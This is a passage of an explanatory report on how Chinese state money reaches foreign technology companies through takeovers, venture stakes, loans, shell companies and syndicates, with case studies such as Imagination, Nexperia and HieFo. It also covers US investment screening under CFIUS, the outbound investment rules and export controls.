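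State money can reach a foreign technology company through a purchase, a minority or venture stake, a loan to a Chinese buyer, or an ordinary loan to the company itself. A purchase gives the investor the most control, since the new owner appoints the board and managers and can license the company's designs to others or move its production, as far as export controls allow. A smaller stake may come with a board seat or the right to attend board meetings without voting. Even an investor with neither often sees technical plans before deciding whether to invest.

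When a state bank finances a takeover, the buyer gets control of the company and the bank gets interest. The loan can also let the buyer make a much larger purchase. If the bank lends 70 percent of the price, a buyer with $300 million can acquire a $1 billion company. An ordinary loan to a company such as Boeing gives the bank only interest and some information about the borrower's finances, not its aircraft designs.

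### The purchases of 2014–18

In December 2008, Chinese regulators lifted a ban on commercial banks lending for foreign takeovers, and buyers at first used the loans mostly for oil and minerals. They turned more to technology after the Big Fund launched in 2014 and the "Made in China 2025" plan of May 2015 set a goal of 70 percent self-sufficiency in ten industries. The table lists some of the best-known bids. Several failed because of objections from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks.

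| Target | Technology | Approximate price | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISSI (United States) | Memory chips for cars and industry | $0.8 billion | Completed, 2015 |
| NXP's radio-power business, now Ampleon (Netherlands) | Chips for mobile-phone masts | $1.8 billion | Completed, 2015 |
| OmniVision (United States) | Image sensors for cameras | $1.9 billion | Completed, 2016 |
| Lumileds (Netherlands and United States) | LEDs | $2.8 billion for 80 percent | Abandoned over CFIUS objections, 2016 |
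| Aixtron (Germany) | Deposition machines for specialised chips | €0.7 billion | President Obama blocked the American part, 2016 |
| Kuka (Germany) | Industrial robots | €4.6 billion | Completed, 2017 |
| NXP's standard-chip business, now Nexperia (Netherlands) | Simple chips for cars and electronics | $2.75 billion | Completed, 2017 |
| Lattice (United States) | Reprogrammable chips | $1.3 billion | President Trump blocked it, 2017 |
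| Imagination (Britain) | Designs for graphics processors | £0.55 billion | Completed, 2017 |
| Xcerra (United States) | Chip-testing machines | $0.6 billion | Abandoned over CFIUS objections, 2018 |

The completed purchases gave China some valuable companies, but none that makes the strongest chokepoint technologies, such as lithography machines, a full set of chip-design software or leading-edge chips. Companies that make these are usually too expensive to buy or too important for a government to allow their sale. In 2015 Tsinghua Unigroup, a Chinese state-backed chip group, prepared a $23 billion offer for the memory maker Micron, but Micron expected CFIUS to reject it and the two sides never signed a deal.

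The bid for Aixtron is some of the best evidence of state involvement. In late 2015 a Chinese customer, San'an Optoelectronics, cancelled most of a large order, and Aixtron's share price collapsed. A few months later, a Chinese investment fund offered to buy the company. The New York Times found financial links between the customer, the bidder and the Chinese state, and the U.S. Treasury said that a company owned by a state-supported chip fund would help pay for the purchase. These links show that the bidder was not an ordinary private investor, but they do not prove that anyone cancelled the order to make Aixtron cheaper.

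Other purchases look more like a spending spree. The Chinese conglomerate HNA used state bank loans to buy a Manhattan skyscraper and a German airport, as well as Ingram Micro, a Californian electronics distributor. HNA went bankrupt in 2021, owing nearly $170 billion. Its creditors sold many of the foreign assets to non-Chinese buyers at a loss, which suggests they had not financed the purchases to gain strategic control.

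### Small stakes in young companies

The best-known study of Chinese venture investment, *China's Technology Transfer Strategy* (2018) by Michael Brown and Pavneet Singh, came from the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. It found that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16 percent of American venture deals from 2015 to 2017. From 2010 to 2017, they joined 81 artificial intelligence funding rounds, which raised about $1.3 billion in total.

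These figures count the full value of any funding round with a Chinese investor, so they overstate how much money came from China. If a Chinese investor puts $2 million into a $20 million round, all $20 million is counted. The study also did not separate state investors from private ones such as Baidu and Tencent, so its numbers are a better guide to how many start-ups had a Chinese investor than to how many had money from the Chinese state.

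Brown and Singh worried more about access than about the amount invested. An early investor can learn which technical approaches look promising and which engineers are good, years before there is a product that export controls could cover. At the time, CFIUS could do little about investments that did not give a foreigner control. The study also found that no part of the U.S. government had a full picture of Chinese investment in American technology.

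State money could also enter through an American fund. A company owned by Beijing's city government invested in Danhua Capital, a venture firm in California. A limited partner may learn little more than how the fund's investments are performing. How much technical information it receives depends on its contract and its relationship with the fund's managers, and outsiders can rarely see either.

### More than $200 billion in loans

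The fullest record of Chinese state lending to rich countries is *Chasing China*, a November 2025 report by AidData, a research lab at the College of William & Mary in Virginia. Over three years, more than 140 researchers gathered some 246,000 sources, including loan contracts, stock-exchange filings and annual reports. For each loan, they recorded where the borrower was registered and where the money was used. If a Cayman Islands company borrows money to buy a Californian firm, many banking statistics count the loan as lending to the Cayman Islands, but AidData counts it as lending to the United States.

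AidData found that Chinese state lenders committed about $202 billion to borrowers and projects in the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than in any other country. About $112 billion, or 55 percent, was general credit for companies. Much of this was revolving credit, which lets a company borrow up to a limit, repay and borrow again. The borrowers included Amazon, Tesla, Boeing and Disney. A large company may keep such a facility in reserve and never use it, so the commitments don't measure what American companies owed.

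Another $45 billion went to buying or expanding existing businesses, and $27 billion to new projects such as gas terminals. Even if all $45 billion had paid for takeovers, that would be only 22 percent of the total. Tang and Condon (2025) therefore go too far when they write in an Associated Press report, *‘China was playing chess while the rest of us were playing checkers’*, that "much of the lending" helped Chinese companies buy stakes in American ones. In the AidData report, Parks, Zhang and colleagues (2025) caution that many of the American loans sought profit, not geopolitical advantage.

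Some of the takeover loans went to non-Chinese buyers. AidData's press release *China’s massive overseas lending portfolio shifts course* (Wooley, 2025) lists part of the Texas chip company Silicon Labs among the high-tech acquisitions that Chinese state lenders financed. Skyworks, a California company, bought that part in 2021, so the purchase gave China no control over the technology. Worldwide, a fifth of Chinese acquisition lending went to buyers from outside mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau.

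### Did the lending shift towards sensitive technology?

AidData found that the share of acquisition lending in "sensitive" sectors rose from 46 percent in 2015 to 88 percent in 2023. Starting from 2015 exaggerates the change because that year's share was unusually low. The average from 2000 to 2023 was 86 percent.

AidData's "sensitive" category also covers much more than advanced technology. AidData includes a sector if at least 10 of 23 countries screened foreign investment in it at some point between 2007 and 2023. Chips and robotics qualify, but so do farming, finance, media and mining. The largest acquisition loan in 2023 was $2 billion for a copper mine in Botswana. Buying a copper mine does not give a Chinese company foreign chip designs, though copper may be strategically important.

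The share of lending that helped Chinese buyers acquire companies in the ten "Made in China 2025" industries nearly doubled between 2000–14 and 2015–23, which is better evidence of a shift than broader measures provide. The timing fits AidData's view that Beijing directed banks to support the plan. But Chinese manufacturers were also becoming richer and more sophisticated, and would probably have bought more foreign technology companies even without that direction.

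### Do four in five purchases succeed?

AidData puts the long-run success rate of Chinese-financed acquisitions at 80 percent in sensitive sectors, compared with 81 percent in all sectors together. The sensitive-sector rate was 68 percent before 2015 and reached 100 percent in 2023.

The same data also yield a lower figure. AidData counts $335 billion of acquisition lending and a further $125.9 billion for deals that failed. Measured by value, the success rate for all sectors is therefore

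335 / (335 + 125.9) = 73 percent.

The 81 percent figure is the simple average of the rates before and after 2015 (72 and 90 percent), which may explain part of the difference. A few very large bids strongly affect the lower figure, because loans of $5 billion or more made up 85 percent of the failed lending.

A bigger problem with the success rate is that buyers chose where to bid. Before 2015, 57 percent of acquisition lending in sensitive sectors went to countries with relatively weak screening of foreign investment. From 2015 to 2023, the share was 80 percent. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 90 percent of bids succeed in those countries and 60 percent succeed elsewhere. The shift would then raise the overall success rate from 77 to 84 percent, even if buyers had become no better at winning approval.

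This is hard to correct for with AidData's figures, because they classify countries by how strict their screening was in 2023. Britain had little power to stop the purchase of Imagination in 2017 but introduced a much stronger law in 2022, so a single label cannot describe both periods. The calculation also leaves out some of the most ambitious bids. Unigroup's offer for Micron, for example, ended before there was a deal to approve, so it would not normally count as a failed acquisition.

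The 100 percent rate in 2023 is the least informative figure because more than half of that year's acquisition lending was for developing countries, and none of the lending in rich countries went to Chinese-owned buyers. The overall rate of 80 percent may accurately describe the outcomes of the loans AidData found, but it is a poor estimate of a Chinese buyer's chances of acquiring an American chip company. Four of the ten bids in the earlier table failed, though that table lists famous cases, which are more likely to be controversial.

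### Shell companies and bank syndicates

An investor can buy a firm through a shell company set up only to own it. The shell is often registered in a place such as the Cayman Islands, where ownership records are hard to obtain. State banks lend to the shell, which buys the firm's shares and appears in the documents as the owner. Officials who want to know who controls the shell may have to trace five or six more companies in several countries. According to AidData, the share of acquisition loans in sensitive sectors that went through shell companies rose from 45 percent before 2015 to 61 percent afterwards.

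The Chinese conglomerate Fosun used this method in 2015 to buy 80 percent of Ironshore, an insurer based in Bermuda. Four Chinese state banks lent $1.2 billion to one of Fosun's Cayman companies. Ironshore owned Wright USA, which sold liability insurance to CIA and FBI officials, so a foreign spy agency could have learned from its files who worked at those agencies and who was in legal trouble. Fosun did not notify CFIUS in advance. CFIUS began a review after the purchase, and Fosun sold Wright USA in 2016. Fosun was owned by its three private founders. The public record does not show whether Chinese intelligence wanted the files or ever saw them.

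In a syndicated loan, several banks lend together. Mixing Chinese and Western banks spreads the risk and makes the Chinese state's part less noticeable. In 2005 the computer maker Lenovo borrowed $600 million from 20 international banks to help buy IBM's personal-computer business. It at first avoided the state-owned Export-Import Bank of China because the deal was politically sensitive, but soon after the purchase it replaced the syndicated loan with one from that bank. Syndicates provided 21 percent of acquisition lending in sensitive sectors before 2015 and 73 percent afterwards.

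Investors from many countries use offshore companies to reduce tax and syndicates to limit their losses, so neither method proves an intention to deceive. AidData found both methods more often in countries with strict screening, which suggests that avoiding attention was part of the purpose. But investors who expect suspicion have a commercial reason to hide Chinese backing, and AidData acknowledges that they may do so without orders from Beijing. According to Brown and Singh, many U.S. law firms also helped, having built a business in structuring Chinese deals to win CFIUS approval.

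### Canyon Bridge, Lattice and Imagination

Canyon Bridge Capital Partners presented itself as an American private equity firm. It had an office in Palo Alto and later recruited Ray Bingham, a well-known Silicon Valley executive, as a partner. In November 2016 it agreed to pay $1.3 billion for Lattice, an Oregon company that makes chips customers can reprogram after manufacture. Reporters soon traced Canyon Bridge's money to the Chinese state. According to a New York Times account quoted by AidData, the firm was created to "obscure the source of capital" and improve the chances of approval. President Trump blocked the purchase in September 2017, partly because of the Chinese government's role in the deal.

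Later that month Canyon Bridge agreed to buy Imagination, a British designer of graphics processors, which are also used for artificial intelligence. Imagination licenses its designs and leaves manufacturing to its customers. Canyon Bridge first arranged to sell MIPS, Imagination's American subsidiary, to a U.S. venture fund, which put the purchase outside CFIUS's jurisdiction. It then lent £551.6 million interest-free to an English shell company, which bought Imagination.

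A Cayman company owned the English shell, and a Delaware fund owned the Cayman company. A Hong Kong company, Yitai Capital, held 99 percent of the fund. Chinese state entities owned Yitai's parent, and China Reform Holdings had the largest stake, at 35 percent. China Reform belongs to the State Council, China's cabinet. State ownership is well documented, but Bingham told the Financial Times in 2017 that the Chinese owners had no say in how Canyon Bridge managed its investments.

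Ron Black, Imagination's chief executive from 2018, gave a very different account in a sworn statement to a British tribunal. He said a China Reform executive met him late at night at a Beijing tea house in March 2019 and told him to bypass Canyon Bridge, transfer the technology to China, have British engineers train Chinese ones, and then lay off the British engineers. In December 2019 Black learned of a plan to put four China Reform representatives on the board. He objected and contacted GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. The attempt to appoint the representatives failed, but Black and two other senior executives left in April 2020.

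Over the next two years, Imagination sold unusually extensive licences to Chinese chip designers, including Moore Threads and Biren. A former employee said each licence came with new documents explaining how the designs worked and a set number of hours with Imagination's most senior engineers. The U.S. government added Moore Threads and Biren to its Entity List in October 2023.

The evidence of state direction is stronger for Imagination than for most acquisitions. One witness said under oath that there had been a direct instruction, and the attempt to change the board fits that account. It is less certain that the state ordered the later licences, because Imagination had always made its money by selling its designs and Chinese start-ups were willing to pay for them. It is also unclear how much the Chinese engineers learned, because one former insider left before any of them had completed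 the training.

Canyon Bridge, which had bought Imagination, put the company up for sale itself in January 2025. British authorities forced a different owner, Nexperia, to sell Newport Wafer Fab. Tang and Condon mistakenly write that the authorities forced the sale of Canyon Bridge's company.

### Wingtech and Nexperia

Nexperia makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips, many of which cost a few cents. Carmakers use hundreds of them in a single vehicle. The company was part of the Dutch chipmaker NXP until February 2017, when two Chinese investment firms, one of them state-owned, bought it partly with an $800 million loan from two Chinese banks and Singapore's DBS. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company with some state shareholders, acquired almost all of Nexperia in 2019 and 2020. Nexperia bought Newport Wafer Fab, Britain's largest chip factory, in 2021. In 2022 the British government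 ordered it to sell 86 percent of the factory.

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 emergency supply law to intervene in Nexperia. The order let the economy minister block or reverse company decisions that might move technology or production out of Europe. Wingtech remained the owner, so the order was narrower than the full control AidData describes. It came a day after Washington issued the Affiliates Rule, which threatened to extend American export restrictions on Wingtech to Nexperia. A week later an Amsterdam court suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive and placed nearly all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under independent management.

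China responded on 4 October by banning exports of chips that Nexperia had finished in China. About 70 percent of Nexperia's products were assembled there, mostly at a plant in Dongguan. Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico, and other carmakers warned they might have to do the same. Other firms made similar chips, but carmakers could not approve and obtain enough replacements within a few weeks. The chips were therefore a chokepoint in the short term, though they would not have been one over several years.

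China began to allow exports for civilian use in November, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, and the Dutch minister suspended the order on 19 November. Supply still did not return to normal. Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan in October because the Chinese unit no longer followed its instructions, and the two halves of the company began to operate separately. In February 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered a formal investigation of Nexperia's management and kept Zhang's suspension in place.

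The public evidence against Zhang concerned his private interests more than orders from the Chinese state. The court heard that Nexperia had agreed to buy $200 million of wafers from another company Zhang controlled, when it needed only $70–80 million worth. Dutch officials also feared that Zhang was moving technology to China, but nobody has published an instruction from Beijing to do so.

The Chinese state, by contrast, imposed the export ban openly. The ban worked because Nexperia's plant was in Dongguan. Philips, NXP's former parent, had set up the plant there long before the sale to Chinese investors, and China could have stopped the same exports if Nexperia had still belonged to a Dutch company. A government that screened buyers but ignored factory locations would have missed the source of China's leverage.

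### HieFo and Emcore

In April 2024 a small company called HieFo bought a chip business from Emcore for about $2.9 million. Emcore, a Californian company, was selling it to concentrate on navigation equipment. The deal included designs and production equipment for indium phosphide chips. Indium phosphide can turn electrical signals into laser light, which silicon does very poorly, so manufacturers use it in the optical links that connect servers in data centres. One of HieFo's founders had been an engineering executive at Emcore.

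HieFo was a Delaware company, but a Chinese citizen controlled it. The buyers did not notify CFIUS, which found the deal later and investigated. On 2 January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo to sell, within 180 days, everything it had bought. The Treasury said CFIUS was worried about access to Emcore's technical knowledge and the diversion of indium phosphide chips away from the United States. The business was not a chokepoint by itself, because larger American companies such as Coherent and Lumentum make similar chips.

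The published order named no Chinese fund, bank or official behind the purchase, and the price was low enough for private investors to pay. The order said only that there was credible evidence that HieFo's controlling owner might act against American security, and that evidence remained secret. Washington did not openly allege that the Chinese state had directed the purchase, and it did not need to prove this, because American law lets a president undo a purchase over what the owner might do in future.

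## How does the United States screen Chinese capital and its own investment in China?

HieFo had owned Emcore's chip business for 20 months when the president ordered it to sell. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) has no deadline for reviewing an unreported deal, so a buyer that doesn't report its purchase can never be sure of keeping it. Since January 2025, the United States has also restricted American investment in Chinese chip, AI and quantum-computing companies.

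### A CFIUS review, step by step

The Treasury chairs CFIUS, and eight other departments and offices vote, including Defense, Commerce and Justice. The committee can review any deal that gives a foreigner control of an American business. The law defines control as the power to decide important matters, such as closing a factory, and sets no ownership percentage, so a large minority shareholder may have it.

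Suppose a fund owned by a Chinese province wants to pay $20 million for 8 percent of a Californian start-up that makes chip-inspection machines, and wants an observer at board meetings. Most filings with the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States are voluntary, but this one is compulsory if the start-up would need a licence to export its machines to the fund. Filing is also compulsory when a buyer at least 49 percent owned by a foreign government takes 25 percent or more of a business with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The parties must file at least 30 days before closing. The fine for not filing can reach $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater, which here is $20 million.

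The parties can send either a short declaration, which the committee assesses in 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a review of up to 45 days, and an investigation can add another 45 days, or 60 in extraordinary circumstances.

CFIUS weighs threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is whether the buyer intends and is able to do harm, which the intelligence agencies assess. Vulnerability is what an enemy could exploit in the American business, such as its being one of the few firms that know how to build its machines. Consequence is the damage to national security if an enemy did exploit it. CFIUS would probably let a Canadian pension fund buy the start-up, because the buyer poses little threat, or let the Chinese province buy a chain of sandwich shops, which offers little to exploit. Vulnerability and consequence resemble the substitution and damage tests for a chokepoint, but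 CFIUS also considers dangers unrelated to supply, such as spying from land beside an air base.

Most deals pass. The committee can approve a deal with conditions, and here might require the fund to give up its observer and avoid technical documents. If the committee tells the parties that it will recommend a ban, they usually withdraw. Otherwise the president has 15 days to decide, and may suspend the deal, ban it or order a sale. To do so, the president needs credible evidence that the foreign owner might act against national security, and must find that other laws are not enough to prevent it. Presidents have used this power about a dozen times since 1990. Courts cannot review the president's findings, but a 2014 appeals court ruling entitles companies to see and answer the unclassified evidence.

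### What the 2018 reform added

Before 2018 the committee could not have reviewed the province's 8 percent stake, because the stake gave the province no control. Congress closed much of this gap with the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), whose full rules took effect in February 2020.

CFIUS can now review a stake of any size in a business with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in decisions about the technology, infrastructure or data. Critical technology is mostly technology that already needs an export licence for some countries. FIRRMA also introduced compulsory filing and let the committee review property deals near military sites and deals designed to evade its review.

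An investor can therefore avoid the minority-stake rules by giving up rights. If the province took only its 8 percent stake and a share of the profits, CFIUS would have no jurisdiction.

### A faster route for trusted investors

President Trump's America First Investment Policy, a February 2025 memorandum, called for closer scrutiny of Chinese investment and easier entry for allies that avoid partnering with American adversaries, according to HSF Kramer's *Observations on the CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury lists technology, farmland, minerals and ports among the sectors where the memorandum sought restrictions.

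The Treasury announced a fast track for investors from allied countries in May 2025 and asked for comments on the details in February 2026. Under this Known Investor Program, a foreign investor would give CFIUS information about its owners and partners before it had a deal to report, so officials could do much of the threat assessment in advance. The proposed criteria include a record of past filings, a clean compliance history and limited ties to adversary countries through ownership, staff and supply chains, according to Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program*. A fund from an allied country might therefore drop a Chinese partner elsewhere to get faster U.S. reviews.

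### American money in Chinese technology

As well as providing money, a good venture investor introduces a start-up to customers, helps it hire managers and makes other investors take it seriously. In August 2023 President Biden issued an executive order to stop American investors from giving such help to Chinese companies working on militarily useful technology. The Treasury's rule implementing the order took effect on 2 January 2025.

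Unlike with CFIUS, American investors must determine for themselves whether the outbound rule bans an investment, and no committee approves each deal. If an investment is allowed but notifiable, they must report it within 30 days of closing. The table simplifies the main thresholds in the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule*.

| Chinese company's activity | Investment banned | Investment notifiable |
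|---|---|---|
| Chip-design software (EDA) | All | – |
| Chip-making machines | Machines for volume production or advanced packaging; anything made only for EUV lithography | – |
| Designing chips | Processors at or above the main export-control threshold | Other chips |
| Making logic chips | 16/14 nm or finer, or non-planar transistors | Older processes |
| Making flash memory | 128 layers or more | Fewer layers |
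| Making DRAM | 18 nm half-pitch or finer | Coarser |
| Packaging | Advanced | Other |
| Developing AI | Over 10²⁵ operations in training, or 10²⁴ using mainly biological sequences; systems intended for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Over 10²³ operations; systems intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics or robot control |

The main export-control threshold for processors is a score of 4,800, calculated by multiplying a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores 4,992, so an American may not invest in a Chinese company that designs an equivalent chip.

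For AI, the number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly

C = 6ND,

where N is the number of parameters (adjustable values) the model uses for each token, or piece of text, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that attracted worldwide attention soon after its release in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That makes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the level for a ban. An American could legally have invested in a company that did nothing more than train such a model, as long as it notified the Treasury and the company was not on a restricted list or building the model for a banned use.

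### The COINS Act and the October 2026 proposal

The programme rested on an executive order, which the next president could easily revoke, until Congress put it into law in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The Act added hypersonic systems and high-performance computing to the sectors covered, and Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia to the countries. The law firm Covington (2025) puts the Act's funding at $150 million. CFIUS had a budget of about $45 million in fiscal 2025, according to Clifford Chance's *The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act* (2025). The Act also requires a process for advisory opinions. Investors had asked for one in 2024, but the Treasury refused, saying it would be a poor use of its staff.

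Enforcement has been light so far. The U.S. Treasury received about 100 notifications in the programme's first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). That number does not measure how well the bans work, because investors who abandon a deal have nothing to report.

In October 2026 the Treasury announced the first penalty under its Outbound Investment Security Program, a $200,000 fine against Amidi, the parent of the Silicon Valley start-up investor Plug and Play (*Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000*, 2026). Amidi had not reported that a Chinese fund it controlled put $92,478, less than half the amount of the fine, into Noematrix, a Shanghai company developing AI for robots.

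On 22 October 2026 the Treasury proposed a much broader rule. It would drop the computing thresholds and ban investment in any Chinese company that develops an AI system, which the proposal calls a "super intelligence system". The definition covers anything that runs on a model, including industrial robots, drones and self-driving cars. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* explains that the technology is moving too fast for one benchmark to identify advanced models. DeepSeek-V3 is a good reason to abandon the old threshold, but a flat ban would also apply to a company whose warehouse robots have no obvious military use.

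The proposal would also ban investment in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), inputs for DUV lithography and optical components for data centres. WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026) describes a further ban on investment in much of biotechnology, including companies that use biological systems to develop drugs. But the rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, such as stock purchases (Wiseman and Tang, *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments*, 2026).

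Another change concerns Chinese companies that move their headquarters abroad. The Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an investment by the American firm Benchmark in Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that had moved to Singapore. According to Rhodium Group, the new rule would count a company as Chinese, wherever it is headquartered, if its main business activities are in China or a Chinese person can direct its management.

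None of this is in force yet. Comments close on 7 December 2026, the Act requires a final rule by 13 March 2027, and the January 2025 rule applies until then.

### The Pentagon's list and the CHIPS Act limits

Section 1260H of a 2021 defence law requires the Pentagon to list Chinese military companies that operate in the United States. The term includes firms that help China apply civilian technology to military uses, so many listed companies mostly serve civilians. The January 2025 list included 134 companies, such as Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Companies can challenge a listing, and the Pentagon removed the chip equipment maker AMEC in December 2024 after the company sued.

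Being on the Pentagon's list damages a company's reputation and, since June 2026, has barred it from Pentagon contracts, but does not by itself make investing in the company illegal. The outbound proposal would ban any otherwise notifiable investment if the Chinese company or an affiliate were on the list. The current outbound rule already does this for companies on several other lists, including the Entity List.

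Companies that accept subsidies under the CHIPS Act of 2022 agree to limit the expansion of their chip factories in China for ten years. They may raise capacity by no more than 5 percent at an existing advanced plant, or 10 percent at one making older chips, such as 28 nm logic. They can build a new plant for older chips only if at least 85 percent of its output goes into products used in China. The Commerce Department can take back the whole subsidy if a company breaks these terms.

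The limits matter most for TSMC and Samsung, which both won subsidies and have factories in China. Because the limits apply to the number of wafers, a company can still fit more memory on each wafer if export controls allow it to import the machines it needs. The limits do not apply to chipmakers that refuse the subsidy.

### Has screening reduced Chinese investment?

Chinese direct investment in the United States fell from roughly $46 billion in 2016 to about $5 billion in 2018. FIRRMA cannot have caused most of that drop, since it became law only in August 2018 and took full effect 18 months later. Beijing had restricted capital leaving the country from late 2016 and pressured spendthrift buyers such as HNA. CFIUS had also become tougher under its existing powers, as the Lattice and Xcerra cases showed.

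*Selective Scrutiny*, a study of technology acquisitions from 2013 to 2023, offers better evidence that American policy mattered. Chinese firms sharply reduced their purchases after FIRRMA, while firms from allied countries did not. A general slump in takeovers would have affected both groups. But the comparison cannot separate FIRRMA's effect from those of Beijing's capital controls, the trade war and other events that affected only Chinese buyers.

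AidData compared Chinese state lending for acquisitions before and after 15 rich countries extended their screening to more sectors. Average annual lending fell in 13 of them. It fell by 62 percent in the United States, 73 percent in Australia and 66 percent overall. The earlier period for the United States includes the buying spree of 2015–17, which ended before the new rules, so the 62 percent drop overstates their effect.

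Lending for new factories and other new projects provides a rough comparison, because few countries screen these. It fell by only 25 percent in the United States. Acquisition lending therefore dropped to 38 percent of its earlier level and new-project lending to 75 percent. If both would have followed the same path without screening, screening reduced acquisition lending by about half:

1 − 0.38/0.75 = 49 percent.

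That estimate is still uncertain. Some investors may have built factories because they could no longer buy companies, which would make the estimated gap too large. AidData also warns that heavy Chinese buying may have led governments to tighten their screening, so its comparison does not prove cause and effect.

AidData also maps American acquisitions in sectors that FIRRMA newly covered and in those it did not. Lending fell substantially in the newly covered sectors and continued in the others. But the maps compare 20 years before the reform with only four years after it. The newly covered sectors are also mostly infrastructure and personal data, so the maps provide little evidence about chip companies, many of which CFIUS could already review.

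Some Chinese buyers turned to countries with weaker screening, and developing countries' share of all acquisition lending rose from 25 percent in 2000–22 to 51 percent in 2023. This diversion defeats the purpose of screening mainly when buyers can find similar technology in another country, as Canyon Bridge did when it bought the British company Imagination within weeks of failing to acquire Lattice.

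Such opportunities are becoming rarer. AidData reports that 37 countries had investment screening laws by 2023, and that 24 of the European Union's 27 members had them by 2025. Beijing is also tightening its controls again. New regulations let it review Chinese companies' foreign deals and stop engineers from leaving the country, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). If Chinese investment in American technology falls further, it will be even harder to tell whether Washington or Beijing was responsible.

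### What can still get through?

CFIUS does not normally review loans, so the general corporate credit that makes up most Chinese state lending in the United States goes unreviewed. CFIUS can act if a lender gains rights like a shareholder's, or if a default makes it likely that the lender will take over the business. The outbound rule treats loans in much the same way. An American bank can accept shares in a Chinese chip company as security for a loan, but taking possession of the shares after a default can count as an investment.

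Passive fund investors are harder to judge. A Chinese state company can invest in an American venture fund without a CFIUS review if an American manager controls the fund and the investor gets no technical information. Officials can rarely check whether the investor has received any.

Hidden ownership is the most serious weakness, because CFIUS can't assess the threat a buyer poses without knowing who the buyer is. According to AidData, two-thirds of China's acquisition lending through shell companies uses shells registered outside the target's country. A Treasury official told Congress in 2023 that CFIUS was redoubling its efforts to identify the limited partners behind funds, but this helps only with deals CFIUS has heard about.

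A Chinese investor can also bid through a company it owns in an allied country. CSIS's *Foreign Investment Attraction and CFIUS* describes a German drug company's bid for another German company. CFIUS flagged the bid because the bidder belonged to a Chinese investment firm and the target had American operations. Without those operations, CFIUS would have had no jurisdiction. It also generally cannot review a Chinese company that opens a new laboratory in California and hires a competitor's engineers, because no existing American business changes hands.

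The outbound rules also have a large gap, because they ban private investments in advanced memory makers such as CXMT but exempt publicly traded shares. The Treasury separately bans Americans from buying shares in companies on a list that includes SMIC, so the exemption's effect depends on which companies the Treasury adds. The main argument for the exemption is that buying shares from another investor gives the company no new money and usually no advice, though it does make the company's next share sale easier.

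### Does screening starve hardware start-ups?

An American company developing a new chip-making machine needs patient investors as much as a Chinese one does. If Washington drives away Chinese investors willing to fund it, the company may have to accept worse terms or close. If it closes, China does not get the technology, but the United States does not benefit from it either. Delays can hurt even deals that CFIUS would approve, because a start-up with three months' cash cannot comfortably wait 90 days for an answer.

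IISD's *Screening of Chinese investments intensifies* says that blocking a Chinese group's stake in the Australian mining company Northern Minerals left the company to raise money on less favourable terms. The Australian builder Probuild went into liquidation after a Chinese state company withdrew its bid. But neither company made advanced hardware, and Probuild might have failed anyway.

The claim that screening deprives American hardware companies of capital is plausible for some companies but unproven for the sector as a whole. The usual reply is that America has plenty of other capital. Even before 2018, Chinese investors joined only a small minority of American venture deals, usually alongside others. Total American venture investment then grew from under $100 billion in 2017 to more than $300 billion in 2021, when much less Chinese money was available. But most of that growth went to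 software and other businesses that can expand quickly, so it is only weak evidence that a company making lithography mirrors could find other investors. A proper test would compare hardware start-ups that had Chinese backers before 2018 with similar ones that did not.

Investors make a similar objection to the outbound rules. When the U.S. Treasury consulted them in 2024, some predicted that investors from other countries would replace American money in China. The Treasury replied that it was working with allies on similar rules and was targeting investments that brought expertise as well as cash. This reply is a better reason to restrict venture firms than to expect Chinese companies to run short of money, since DeepSeek, for example, found plenty at home.

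The case for screening Chinese investment in American start-ups is strongest when the investor wants access to the technology, because money from another investor cannot undo that access. A start-up can still take Chinese money if the investor gives up any right to see its work, but few investors want to put $20 million into an unproven machine they are not allowed to inspect.

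## How does the United States use its chokepoints against China?

Investment screening can stop a Chinese fund from buying a chip company, but the company can still sell its products to China. To restrict those sales, the United States uses export controls, which require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical information abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes the rules and issues the licences. A 2018 law lets BIS change the rules without consulting the public, so a control can begin or end almost immediately.

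### How an export control works

BIS has authority over anything in the United States and over American-made goods wherever they are. It also claims authority over a foreign-made product if American parts make up more than a set share of its value, normally 25 percent for goods going to China. Under the foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over certain other foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment.

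Whether the seller needs a licence then depends on the item, its destination, the buyer and the buyer's purpose. The item list describes goods by their technical features. For example, any data-centre processor that scores 4,800 or more on the performance measure described earlier needs a licence for China, whoever buys it. End-use rules also cover ordinary goods that are not on the list. A seller needs a licence for an unlisted valve, for instance, if they know it will go into an advanced Chinese chip factory. End-user rules apply to particular buyers. To supply most companies on the Entity List, a seller needs a licence for everything under BIS's authority, including office printers.

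BIS reviews some licence applications case by case and others under a "presumption of denial", which means it will almost certainly refuse them. It can therefore allow or block a trade by changing how it reviews applications. It can also privately write to a company to require licences for a particular product.

### A machine from South Korea

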